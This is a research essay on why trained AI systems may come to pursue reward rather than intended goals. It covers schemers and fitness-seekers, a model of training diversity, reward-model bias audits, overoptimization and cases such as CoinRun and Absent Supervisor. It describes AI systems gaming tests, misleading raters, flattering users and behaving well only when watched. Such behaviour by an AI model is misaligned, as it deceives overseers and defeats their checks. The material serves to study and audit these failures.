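If 20 tasks in 1,000 have a faulty test, the first three patterns can each earn 1,000 points, while the intended one earns 980. Training can therefore push a model away from the intended pattern, but it rewards the other three equally. In practice, their rewards are only roughly equal, because a schemer has to understand its situation well enough to do what training rewards, and a kludge needs the right collection of drives for its training tasks.

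A model that cheats on tests could be either a kludge or a reward-seeker, and the cheating alone doesn't show which. The difference matters because a kludge is unlikely to carry out a strategy unlike anything in its training, whereas a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available.

Mallen has since said that he should have emphasized what the model leaves out. An AI might reflect on its motives and change them, and he thinks this could turn out to be the most important influence. He compares this with people, whose ancestors' survival explains some of their motives but whose culture explains much more. AIs with lasting memory that communicate with one another could likewise change their motives after training. The causal graph is therefore most useful for predicting what an AI will be like when training ends.

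### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) extends the worry from reward to its neighbours in the causal graph. A fitness-seeker is an AI that wants influence over the deployed model for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to such influence. Reward is one possibility, and the post describes three idealised types:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
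- A return-on-the-action seeker wants the quantity that reinforces its current action, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow.
- A deployment influence seeker wants training to keep it, even if that means giving up reward now.

Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an answer, and then an agent that maximizes the episode's undiscounted total reward behaves the same as a return-on-the-action seeker. The two can differ when rewards arrive along the way. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 immediately or 1.05 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total-reward maximizer waits for the 1.05, while the return-on-the-action seeker takes the 1 because the later reward is discounted to 0.945.

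Some types are also easier for developers to detect than others. Developers could give an AI real control over its own training in a sealed environment and tell it that they have done so. If it believes them, an AI that cares only about the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A deployment influence-seeker would behave well, since misbehaving might lead the developers to discard it. If developers keep training away the reward-seekers they notice, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to detect.

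Reward doesn't distinguish between equally successful motives, so Redwood Research considers other tendencies of training. Every task strengthens a single goal that applies everywhere, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. A schemer also has to keep checking whether playing along still serves its long-term goal. If the answer in training is always yes, that extra reasoning never increases reward, and it may weaken or never develop, leaving a fitness-seeker. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong these tendencies are. Narrow drives also have an advantage, because a network may learn each of them before it has any general idea of reward.

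### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* turns the advantage of a goal that applies everywhere into a mathematical model. Its author divides the answers a model gives during training into those that reason about how to get reward and those that don't. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the model in each training environment, such as a set of coding tasks with its own grader:

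- p is the propensity, or the probability that an answer is reward-seeking.
- s is the reward-seeking skill, or the average reward of those answers.
- l is the local skill, or the average reward of the other answers, which rely on habits suited to that environment.

The expected reward is

J = p·s + (1 − p)·l

and the skill gap is s − l. Each of the three numbers is an S-shaped function of a quantity that training can push up or down without limit: p = σ(z), s = σ(x) and l = σ(y), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). If training moves z, x and y in whatever direction raises the expected reward, they change at these rates:

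dz/dt = a·p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = b·p·s(1 − s)

dy/dt = c·(1 − p)·l(1 − l)

The learnabilities a, b and c set how fast training changes each quantity. Reward-seeking spreads only while it earns more reward than the alternative, and it spreads slowly while it is rare because p(1 − p) is tiny. Each skill improves only as much as the model uses it. A model that starts with p at 1% uses the local skill 99% of the time, so that skill may close the gap before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, reward-seeking can still win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or, without that advantage, if its own skill improves fast enough.

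With several environments, progress in one also transfers to the others. Suppose that the habit of thinking about the grader transfers perfectly while local skills don't transfer at all. With N identical environments, z then rises N times as fast, and y rises no faster than before. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that reward-seeking answers already earn full reward (s = 1), that the local skill starts at 0.5 and that a = c. Dividing the rate for z by the rate for y gives dz/dy = N·p/l, and integrating this gives

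z − e^(−z) = N(y − e^(−y)) + constant

For a model that starts with 1% reward-seeking answers, the equation gives these results:

| Number of environments | Reward-seeking answers by the time the local skill reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 20 | over 99.9% |

The change is abrupt because each increase in reward-seeking speeds up the next. Reward-seeking takes about 18 environments to reach 50% from a start of 1%, about 180 from 0.1% and about 1,800 from 0.01%, so a starting propensity ten times smaller needs roughly ten times as many environments. The post's plot of required diversity against starting propensity is also nearly straight on logarithmic scales. In its simulations of up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, reward-seeking still increases with diversity if it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills.

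The calculation above assumes that reward-seeking transfers between environments better than local skills do, and this assumption needs checking. If both transferred perfectly, N would multiply both rates and cancel out. A thousand coding environments whose tests all have the same weakness may therefore do little to favour reward-seeking, since one habit of exploiting that weakness would work in all of them. Environments with different graders should favour it more, because a fixed habit would fail in some of them, while working out what each grader rewards would still succeed.

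A commenter objected that the model leaves out the resources used by the extra reasoning. Thinking about the grader takes space in the answer and capacity in the network, and the AI still has to do the task. If reward-seeking depends on the local skill anyway, improving that skill directly may be a better use of those resources. Suppose the extra reasoning lowers reward by 0.02 in the example above. Once the local skill passes 0.98, reward-seeking earns less than the alternative, and further training reduces it. The commenter noted that limited resources can also favor reward-seeking, since one general skill may require less capacity than hundreds of local ones. The post explicitly sets aside penalties for long reasoning, so the objection identifies a real gap in the model.

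The author calls several other assumptions unrealistic, including that answers come in just two kinds and that local skill doesn't carry over to reward-seeking skill. If it did carry over, reward-seeking would become dominant more easily. The post proposes testing the model on language models trained to have known skill gaps and starting propensities, first in single environments and then in groups. Until someone does this, the numbers above only illustrate a mechanism and can't be used to estimate how many environments are too many.

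### What the model was like before reinforcement learning

The starting propensity depends largely on pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict human text. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that this is why current assistants seem nice. A person can watch someone join a queue and learn what queuing leads to without wanting to join, but a language model that learns to predict the next word also becomes disposed to write it. People usually write kind things without an ulterior motive, so a model that imitates them learns mostly sincere kindness.

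Byrnes estimates that imitation explains 99% of what language models can do. In his invented example, an untrained network might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of producing a certain difficult proof. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on people's or AIs' ratings raises it to 1%, and training on automatically checked answers raises it to 30%. Measured in bits (doublings of the probability), pretraining contributes about 156 and the two later stages, both reinforcement learning, contribute about 8, so imitation's share in this example is closer to 95%. Reinforcement learning still makes the proof 300 times as likely, and an increase of that size could also make a rare motive common if that motive earned more reward.

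Byrnes himself expects the benefit of pretraining to shrink. In his account, training on ratings removes incoherent and grumpy behaviour but can't separate sincere kindness from kindness that will end when an opportunity arises. Training on automatically checked answers then rewards success by any means, which increases the share of callous behaviour. He cites users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 grew more sensitive to the grader's preferences during reinforcement learning. Skade's chatbot gets even less help from human text, because its critic starts untrained and has no human-like tendencies to preserve.

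The starting point matters most when two motives earn the same reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows why with a simple policy that chooses among a few options. Each option has an underlying score, and training changes that score in proportion to

probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model completes a task for good reasons 30% of the time, completes it for bad reasons 10% of the time and fails otherwise. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The score for good reasons rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the score for bad reasons rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. The more common motive extends its lead, even though both motives earn the same reward for success. If the starting shares were swapped, the bad reasons would extend their lead instead, and the model's success rate during training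 would be the same.

When cheating earns more reward than honest work, starting with more honest attempts than cheats may only delay the cheating. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly and has a cheat that always works. If it starts with 30% honest attempts, 5% cheating and 65% failures, the score for honest work rises about four times as fast as the score for cheating. Once the failures have disappeared and the model is at 95% honest work and 5% cheating, the average reward is 0.81. Honest work earns only 0.80, so training lowers its score and raises the score for cheating. With enough training, this model always ends up cheating. Stopping early can prevent that, as can a very low starting rate of cheating if training is short, but neither is certain to work, because training uses random samples and a few early cheats can tip a run that would otherwise have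 stayed honest.

This somewhat supports Skade's suggestion that designers might stop training the critic before it learns to value reward. It also shows that they might have little time, because in this example the pressure to cheat becomes visible only after honest performance is already good, which is when a developer would probably be most satisfied with the run.

Experiments with real networks support parts of this picture. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a language model first trained to behave in several distinct ways, one of which was to reason in Chinese and refuse to answer a held-out set of questions. Reinforcement learning on different questions, which rewarded only the final answer, made the model reason in Chinese more and more often. Its performance on the held-out questions fell, mainly because it now refused them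 as part of the same pattern. The experiment shows that reward can select a whole pattern of behaviour by accident. Because the researchers built the mixture deliberately, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

A behaviour can also be too rare for reinforcement learning to find. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports experiments in which models had to learn when to switch from one action to another. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the pretraining data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups of sampled answers learned it. At 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. A reward-seeking habit that is rare enough at the start might also never take hold. But a habit learned in some environments can spread to one where training never rewarded it. In one run, the model never tried the switch under one of the rules, yet its probability of switching under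 that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that a model in training explores reasons for acting as well as actions. Because different motives can lead to the same rewarded behavior, developers may be able to influence those reasons without cutting the model off from high reward. This should work best where good and bad motives earn the same reward. Where raters predictably reward falsehoods, honest motives still earn less, so shaping the model's initial motives has to work against the reward.

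### Critics that match neither hypothesis

A critic may also learn the messy collection of patterns that Skade considers plausible, which follows neither the intended values nor the grader. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that a very powerful AI with such a critic might fill the universe with something like text conversations that faintly resemble people solving problems together. Skade also allows that the result might be a slightly distorted version of the intended values, with distortions he expects to matter more as the AI can search more options.

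Simple agents give some reason to take untidy values seriously. One trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun learned to head for the end of the level instead. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' behaviour in those environments. For a chatbot, a confident tone might be more salient than the truth or the rater's beliefs. A critic that scored confidence highly would look honest with some raters and flattering with others.

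The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of mind will think about the world in roughly the same concepts, offers some hope of tidier values. But Skade suspects that kindness, helpfulness and honor are less natural concepts than they seem to people. One commenter argued that natural concepts shape the world model more than they shape the critic, but granted that the reward itself might follow some natural pattern, which the critic could then learn.

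The reply to that comment was more hopeful. The replier thought that the world model's concepts bias what the critic learns but don't determine it, and that pretraining on human text makes those concepts more human. Language models can also serve as graders that apply ethical criteria. The replier called this a step in the right direction but not enough for optimism.

Even if the critic does use natural concepts, it could still track either honesty or the rater's beliefs, because a good world model of conversations contains both. Natural concepts make the critic's values more likely to be ones a person could recognise, which would help with inspecting it, but no more likely to be the intended ones.

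### Facts to collect about a training run

Someone judging a particular training run should find out:

- **How the grader errs.** What share of the rewarded answers would the designers have rejected on closer inspection, and could the model have predicted which ones?
- **How the model started.** How often did it reason about the grader before reinforcement learning began, and how often did it already cheat?
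- **Whether such reasoning paid.** On the same tasks, did answers that considered the grader earn more than answers that didn't, after any penalty for length?
- **How varied the training was.** How many different graders were there, and could one fixed habit have exploited most of them?
- **How long training continued.** Did the developers keep going after honest performance levelled off, and did they save checkpoints from before and after that point?
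- **What they trained away.** Did they penalise visible signs of reward-seeking, which could have left a motive that is harder to see?
- **Whether there was a critic.** If so, did it start from a pretrained model, and does the finished system use it to choose its actions?

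## Measuring the gap between a reward signal and what people want

The argument that a critic will come to follow its raters depends on mistakes the critic can predict. Developers can look for such mistakes directly, often before they train anything on the reward signal. They usually do this by auditing the reward model, changing one property that should not affect an answer's quality and checking whether the score changes.

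### Why random errors matter less

Suppose the reward for an answer has three parts:

r = q + b·f + e

Here q is the quality the designers care about. The feature f is 1 if the answer has some irrelevant property, such as a confident tone, and 0 if it doesn't. The bonus that property earns is b, and e is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to anything the critic can observe.

A critic that learns to predict reward as well as possible ends up estimating the average reward for each kind of answer, which is q + b·f. The random part averages out, so learning about the rater doesn't help the critic predict it. The bonus is a systematic error that doesn't average out, so it favours a critic that takes the tone into account, just as the raters' mistaken beliefs favoured the rater-belief predictor in the earlier description-length calculation.

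Whether an error counts as random depends on what the critic can observe. If a rater marks answers down when she is hungry, her errors follow a pattern, but they are random to a critic that sees only the conversation. A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so scoring an answer twice can't show that an error is random. The auditor has to check whether the errors follow a pattern across new answers.

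### The steps of an audit

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, audited four reward models and three language models that act as judges. Their procedure is a good template:

1. Choose a property that should not matter. They chose five: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.
2. Build matched pairs of answers that differ only in that property. They used 100 questions per property and had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate it. Rewriting also changes other things by accident, so they had the model rewrite the result back again and compared the two rewritten versions with each other.
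3. Score both answers with the reward model and record which one scores higher.
4. Ask people which answer is better. They collected three judgements per pair and took the majority.
5. Check whether the disagreements between the reward model and the people lean in one direction, and whether the same lean appears in new pairs.

The first step takes some judgement, because few properties are always irrelevant. Confident wording is useful when the answer is right, so *BiasReducer* (2026) counts it as a bias only where the reward model prefers it regardless of correctness. Auditors can also search for properties that nobody thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then filters those explanations by editing the answers, which left six candidate biases. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an automatic search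 of RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark, that rediscovered the known patterns of length and formatting. In the maths questions, the search found that a teacherly opening line distinguished the preferred answers more than correctness did. It covered only the data, so it doesn't show that any reward model had learned the pattern.

The fourth step can also go wrong. Paid raters who spend a few minutes on a pair may share the misconceptions of the people who supplied the training labels, in which case the audit will miss the errors that matter most. For factual questions, it is safer to choose ones whose answers are already known.

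### A small audit with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor writes 200 pairs of answers to test two reward models, A and B. Both answers in a pair make the same claim, one confidently and the other with hedges. Careful judges who know the subject prefer the confident version in the 100 pairs where the claim is well supported, and the hedged version in the 100 where it is doubtful. All the numbers are invented.

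| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the confident version higher where the judges prefer it | 90 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Scores the confident version higher where the judges prefer the hedged one | 60 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Skew: how often the confident version wins overall | 75% | 50% |
| Miscalibration: how often the model disagrees with the judges | 35% | 35% |

Each model disagrees with the judges in 70 pairs. Model B favours the more confidently worded answer in 35 of its 70, as expected if its mistakes were random. Model A favours it in 60, and a fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million attempts. Learning to recognise confident wording would therefore help a critic trained on A's scores but not one trained on B's. B's errors might still depend on something else, such as the topic of the question.

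The comparison with a coin works here because the judges split evenly. If they had preferred the confident version in 180 of the 200 pairs, a model that reversed 10% of their choices at random would disagree 18 times in one direction and twice in the other. The auditor should therefore compare the error rate in each group of pairs rather than the raw counts.

It also helps to compare the size of the bias with the effect of something that ought to matter, such as correctness. Suppose A gives confident wording an extra 0.8 points on average and gives a correct answer 1.2 points more than a wrong one. A correct but hedged answer then still scores 0.4 points higher on average than a wrong but confident one. If the bonus for confidence rose above 1.2, the wrong answer would usually score higher.

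*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 reward models and examined five closely. On 2,123 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, leading models tended to favour the anti-stereotype for race and religion but the stereotype for gender and profession. These biases partly cancelled, so an overall score near zero looked like neutrality. An auditor should break the results down by category before concluding a model has no bias.

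The way auditors pose the task can also create an apparent error. In one of the same tests, a 70-billion-parameter model picked the more pleasant of two situations only 42% of the time, worse than chance. When auditors asked for a pleasant situation in the prompt, it picked correctly 69% of the time, so the first result was weak evidence about the model's values.

### Length, confidence and style

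Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs on average. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time, so choosing the opposite answer would have matched people better. The models strongly favoured lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of list-formatting pairs.

Their results for agreement with the user resemble those of model B in the invented audit. The reward models scored flattering answers higher about as often as people preferred them, so they had no clear overall bias towards flattery, but they disagreed with people about which answer was better in about 41% of pairs. The language-model judges were biased towards flattery. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

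The researchers traced part of the problem to the training labels. In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Reward models can exaggerate such patterns. On the same matched pairs, the correlation between having more of a property and being preferred, averaged across the five properties, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model.

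In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, so that the results wouldn't depend on raters' taste. To test for length bias, they used school maths problems with a short correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a padded correct answer (477 words). The oldest model did no better than chance at choosing between the short correct answer and the wrong one, but it usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

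The audit tested for a bias toward confidence by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers. When the correct answer was hedged this way, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also ranked an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. This bias is the closest in the audit to the Great Wall example, because a falsehood scores higher when it sounds certain.

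Style had a weaker effect. The researchers measured how much an answer read like the work of each of ten language models and compared this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. A critic could use style to predict reward, but style would help far less than confidence.

### Agreement with the user

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was common in five AI assistants. They also found that models trained on human preferences often scored agreement with the user above a correct answer. Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on newer reward models. They kept only the questions a reward model got right without a user's suggestion, then added one and counted how often the model scored the suggested answer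 highest.

| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The first column should be zero, since each model could identify the right answer. Even the best model agreed with the mistaken user almost a quarter of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by editing the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

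It is less clear that human raters are the cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large datasets of human choices between answers. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. In an earlier check, this grader had matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

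| Source of the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was therefore justified, because the user was right. The last column is the better test of systematic error, and the three groups differ widely on it. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured answers that endorsed bad moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured them. An auditor needs to know whose choices a system was trained on.

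Rewarding a model for agreeing with valid claims can still cause problems. The researchers point out that a model trained on many such claims may learn to associate agreement in general with reward, even if no rater made a mistake.

Using AI raters doesn't remove the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports that a reward model fitted to an AI's preferences gave a positive weight to sycophancy, although the written principles guiding that AI discouraged it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small language model against AI judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that de-emphasised them. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so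 the experiment shows that a judge's instructions can increase sycophancy but provides little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, and some of its preferences come from that model rather than from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about personal achievement and freedom relatively higher, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

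To check the cause, the researchers trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preferences with the same settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more in their experiments. Other researchers had trained another pair of reward models with a method that preserves more of the base model, and that pair still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

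If a reward model favours "freedom" because of its base model, modelling the human raters' beliefs won't help a critic predict that preference. The critic would have to learn the reward model's own tendencies. Evidence that a critic ignores human beliefs therefore would not show that it tracks quality, because it could still be predicting what the reward model favours.

### Automatic tests

Automatic graders can have systematic errors too. Suppose a coding agent must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts with 0 as the largest number so far will pass all the tests, but it will return 0 for a list containing only −3 and −1. The error is systematic because programs with this fault pass every time, whereas a test that sometimes fails because the server is busy produces random errors.

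Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give the number of unit tests passed as an example of a reward that only approximates what a designer wants. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues any fixed reward based only on outcomes will do great harm unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Their theorem doesn't measure how often faulty code passes real tests.

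When the reward comes from running tests on code, a developer can measure the gap with matched pairs of programs. She takes correct programs, puts one known fault into a copy of each, runs the tests on both and counts how many faulty copies pass. She should also include unusual but correct programs, because tests can reject good code. If 6 of 40 faulty copies pass, and all 6 give wrong answers only on negative numbers, the tests' errors are easy to predict. Modelling such a grader requires knowing what the tests check, but not representing anyone's beliefs.

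### What happens when a system pursues the score

An audit covers the answers the auditor thought to test, but training can lead a model to write quite different ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens then. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices and then optimised a language model's answers against the proxies.

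They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model with PPO. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. They fitted the gold score R with these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

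The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it is lost. Both depend on factors such as the proxy's size. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

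With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold score. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping sooner on the same curve, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

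If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average. With equal variance in the gold score and the noise, each extra proxy point would add an average of half a gold point. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or some other kind of error was present. The labels contained no noise, since the answer with the higher gold score was always marked as preferred.

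*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these results, reporting that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO when GPT-4's judgements are used to measure quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly as √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that range. The trend held, with a slightly looser fit, when they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. The noise mostly affected pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label does the least damage. They did not test labels that were wrong in a consistent direction.

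Both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments use a reward model as the ground truth, so neither can reveal mistakes that people make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training a language model on human feedback made human evaluators accept its wrong answers more often. An error rate measured before training may therefore be too low afterwards. If so, the earlier description-length calculation, which held the rate fixed, underestimates how much a critic could gain by modelling the rater.

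Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for long answers. The answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and did worse on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty. Judged by length alone, the penalty would have looked like a success. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a substitution like this. They recommend checking answers produced by optimising against the corrected reward, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

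None of these experiments shows that a critic has learned to model its grader. In best-of-n sampling, the language model never changes and no critic is involved, yet choosing the highest-scoring of many answers is enough to find the proxy's mistakes. A biased reward model can be exploited, and a falling gold score shows that optimisation has exploited it, but neither shows what the system represents.

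A developer whose system has a critic can run the critic on the same matched pairs. If it scores confident answers higher even where careful judges prefer the hedged ones, it has learned the bias. But the bias may be only a crude habit, like the chatbot's habit of repeating popular beliefs without representing any rater.

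## What trained systems have done with flawed reward signals

A system can cheat out of crude habit or because it has a model of the grader, so published cases of cheating support different conclusions. A narrow habit that happened to be rewarded is enough to explain some of them. In others, the behaviour changes with the grader, or makes sense only as an attempt to influence the grading. Sometimes a language model also discusses the grader in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Those passages are the most striking evidence, though not always the most reliable.

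### Habits that happened to pay

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. One robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which made raters think it had a grip. The researchers then added lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

The reward favoured a false belief over the truth here, as it did with the Great Wall. But the system could have learned this behaviour without any idea of a rater. The camera was fixed, so one position of the hand won approval repeatedly, and trial and error could find and reinforce it. Moving the camera would help to separate the two explanations, provided the system could sense where the camera was. A system that had learned something about the viewer would move the hand to the new line of sight, while one with a fixed habit would leave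 the hand where it was.

The reward signal in the video game CoinRun had no flaw. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they ran to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

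Because PPO trains a critic alongside the actor, the researchers could examine the two separately. They compared the critic's scores for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The scores were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

| What the critic tracks | Coin in the middle of the level | End of the level, no coin |
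|---|---|---|
| What produces the reward | High | Low |
| What the designers wanted | High | Low |
| What the trained critic scored | Low | High |

The coin was both the source of the reward and what the designers wanted, so a critic that tracked either one would have scored it highly. The trained critic did not, so CoinRun supports neither niceness nor reward prediction in the strong sense. Even if the critic had valued the coin, the result would have been consistent with both. The critic did predict reward in the weak sense, since the wall and the coin were always together in training. The result is a small example of the untidy values that Skade considers plausible.

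The actor and the critic had learned different things. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent ran through and kept going right, although the critic's score peaked just before the wall. Someone who had read this critic's values perfectly would still have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly. That is possible because PPO stops using the critic once training ends. An agent that consulted the critic before every move, as Skade's chatbot does, would presumably have stopped at the wall.

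Success rates can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, describes an agent that was trained on 100,000 levels and got the coin in 59.13% of cases, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agents pursued the coin far more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Varying the coin's position works only because the agents are still rewarded for reaching it. If a rater rewarded falsehoods, more varied training would reinforce the wrong behavior.

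An agent can also come to value a step on the way to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, rewarding it for opening chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them and the delay reduced its discounted reward. A chatbot might similarly come to seek its users' thanks if thanks had usually preceded a good rating.

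### Behaviour that depends on the grader

To show that behaviour depends on the grader, an experimenter has to change the grader and keep the rest of the task the same. A grid game called Absent Supervisor is designed for this test. The agent can reach its goal by a safe route or by a shorter one through a penalised square. It can see whether a supervisor is present, and it loses reward for taking the shortcut only if one is. A second score, which the agent never sees, includes the penalty whether or not the supervisor is present.

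Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted this and eight other games from AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection, into text. Four language models played without any training on the games, and their instructions didn't describe the rewards or penalties. All four preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao count this as specification gaming, but it shows no dependence on the grader. The models hadn't been told about the penalty, so they had little reason to avoid the shorter route.

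Çağatan and Zhao used another of the games, Boat Race, to test whether vague instructions were the main problem. The agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction and is meant to complete laps. Telling one Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. A Qwen model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without being told the goal. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that vague instructions are not the main problem. But the comparison could equally mean that the first model was worse at steering, so it doesn't show that the model's remaining shortfall came from gaming the reward.

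Good behaviour can be just as misleading. In a game about an off switch, the reasoning Qwen model earned a high hidden score because it didn't avoid the square that might shut it down. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for something to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models on four of the games with GRPO, which has no critic. Before training, these models scored near the bottom on both visible reward and hidden points, with no gap between the two. After training on Absent Supervisor, two of three runs of a 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 points of visible reward and 10 hidden points. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 points of visible reward and 25 hidden points.

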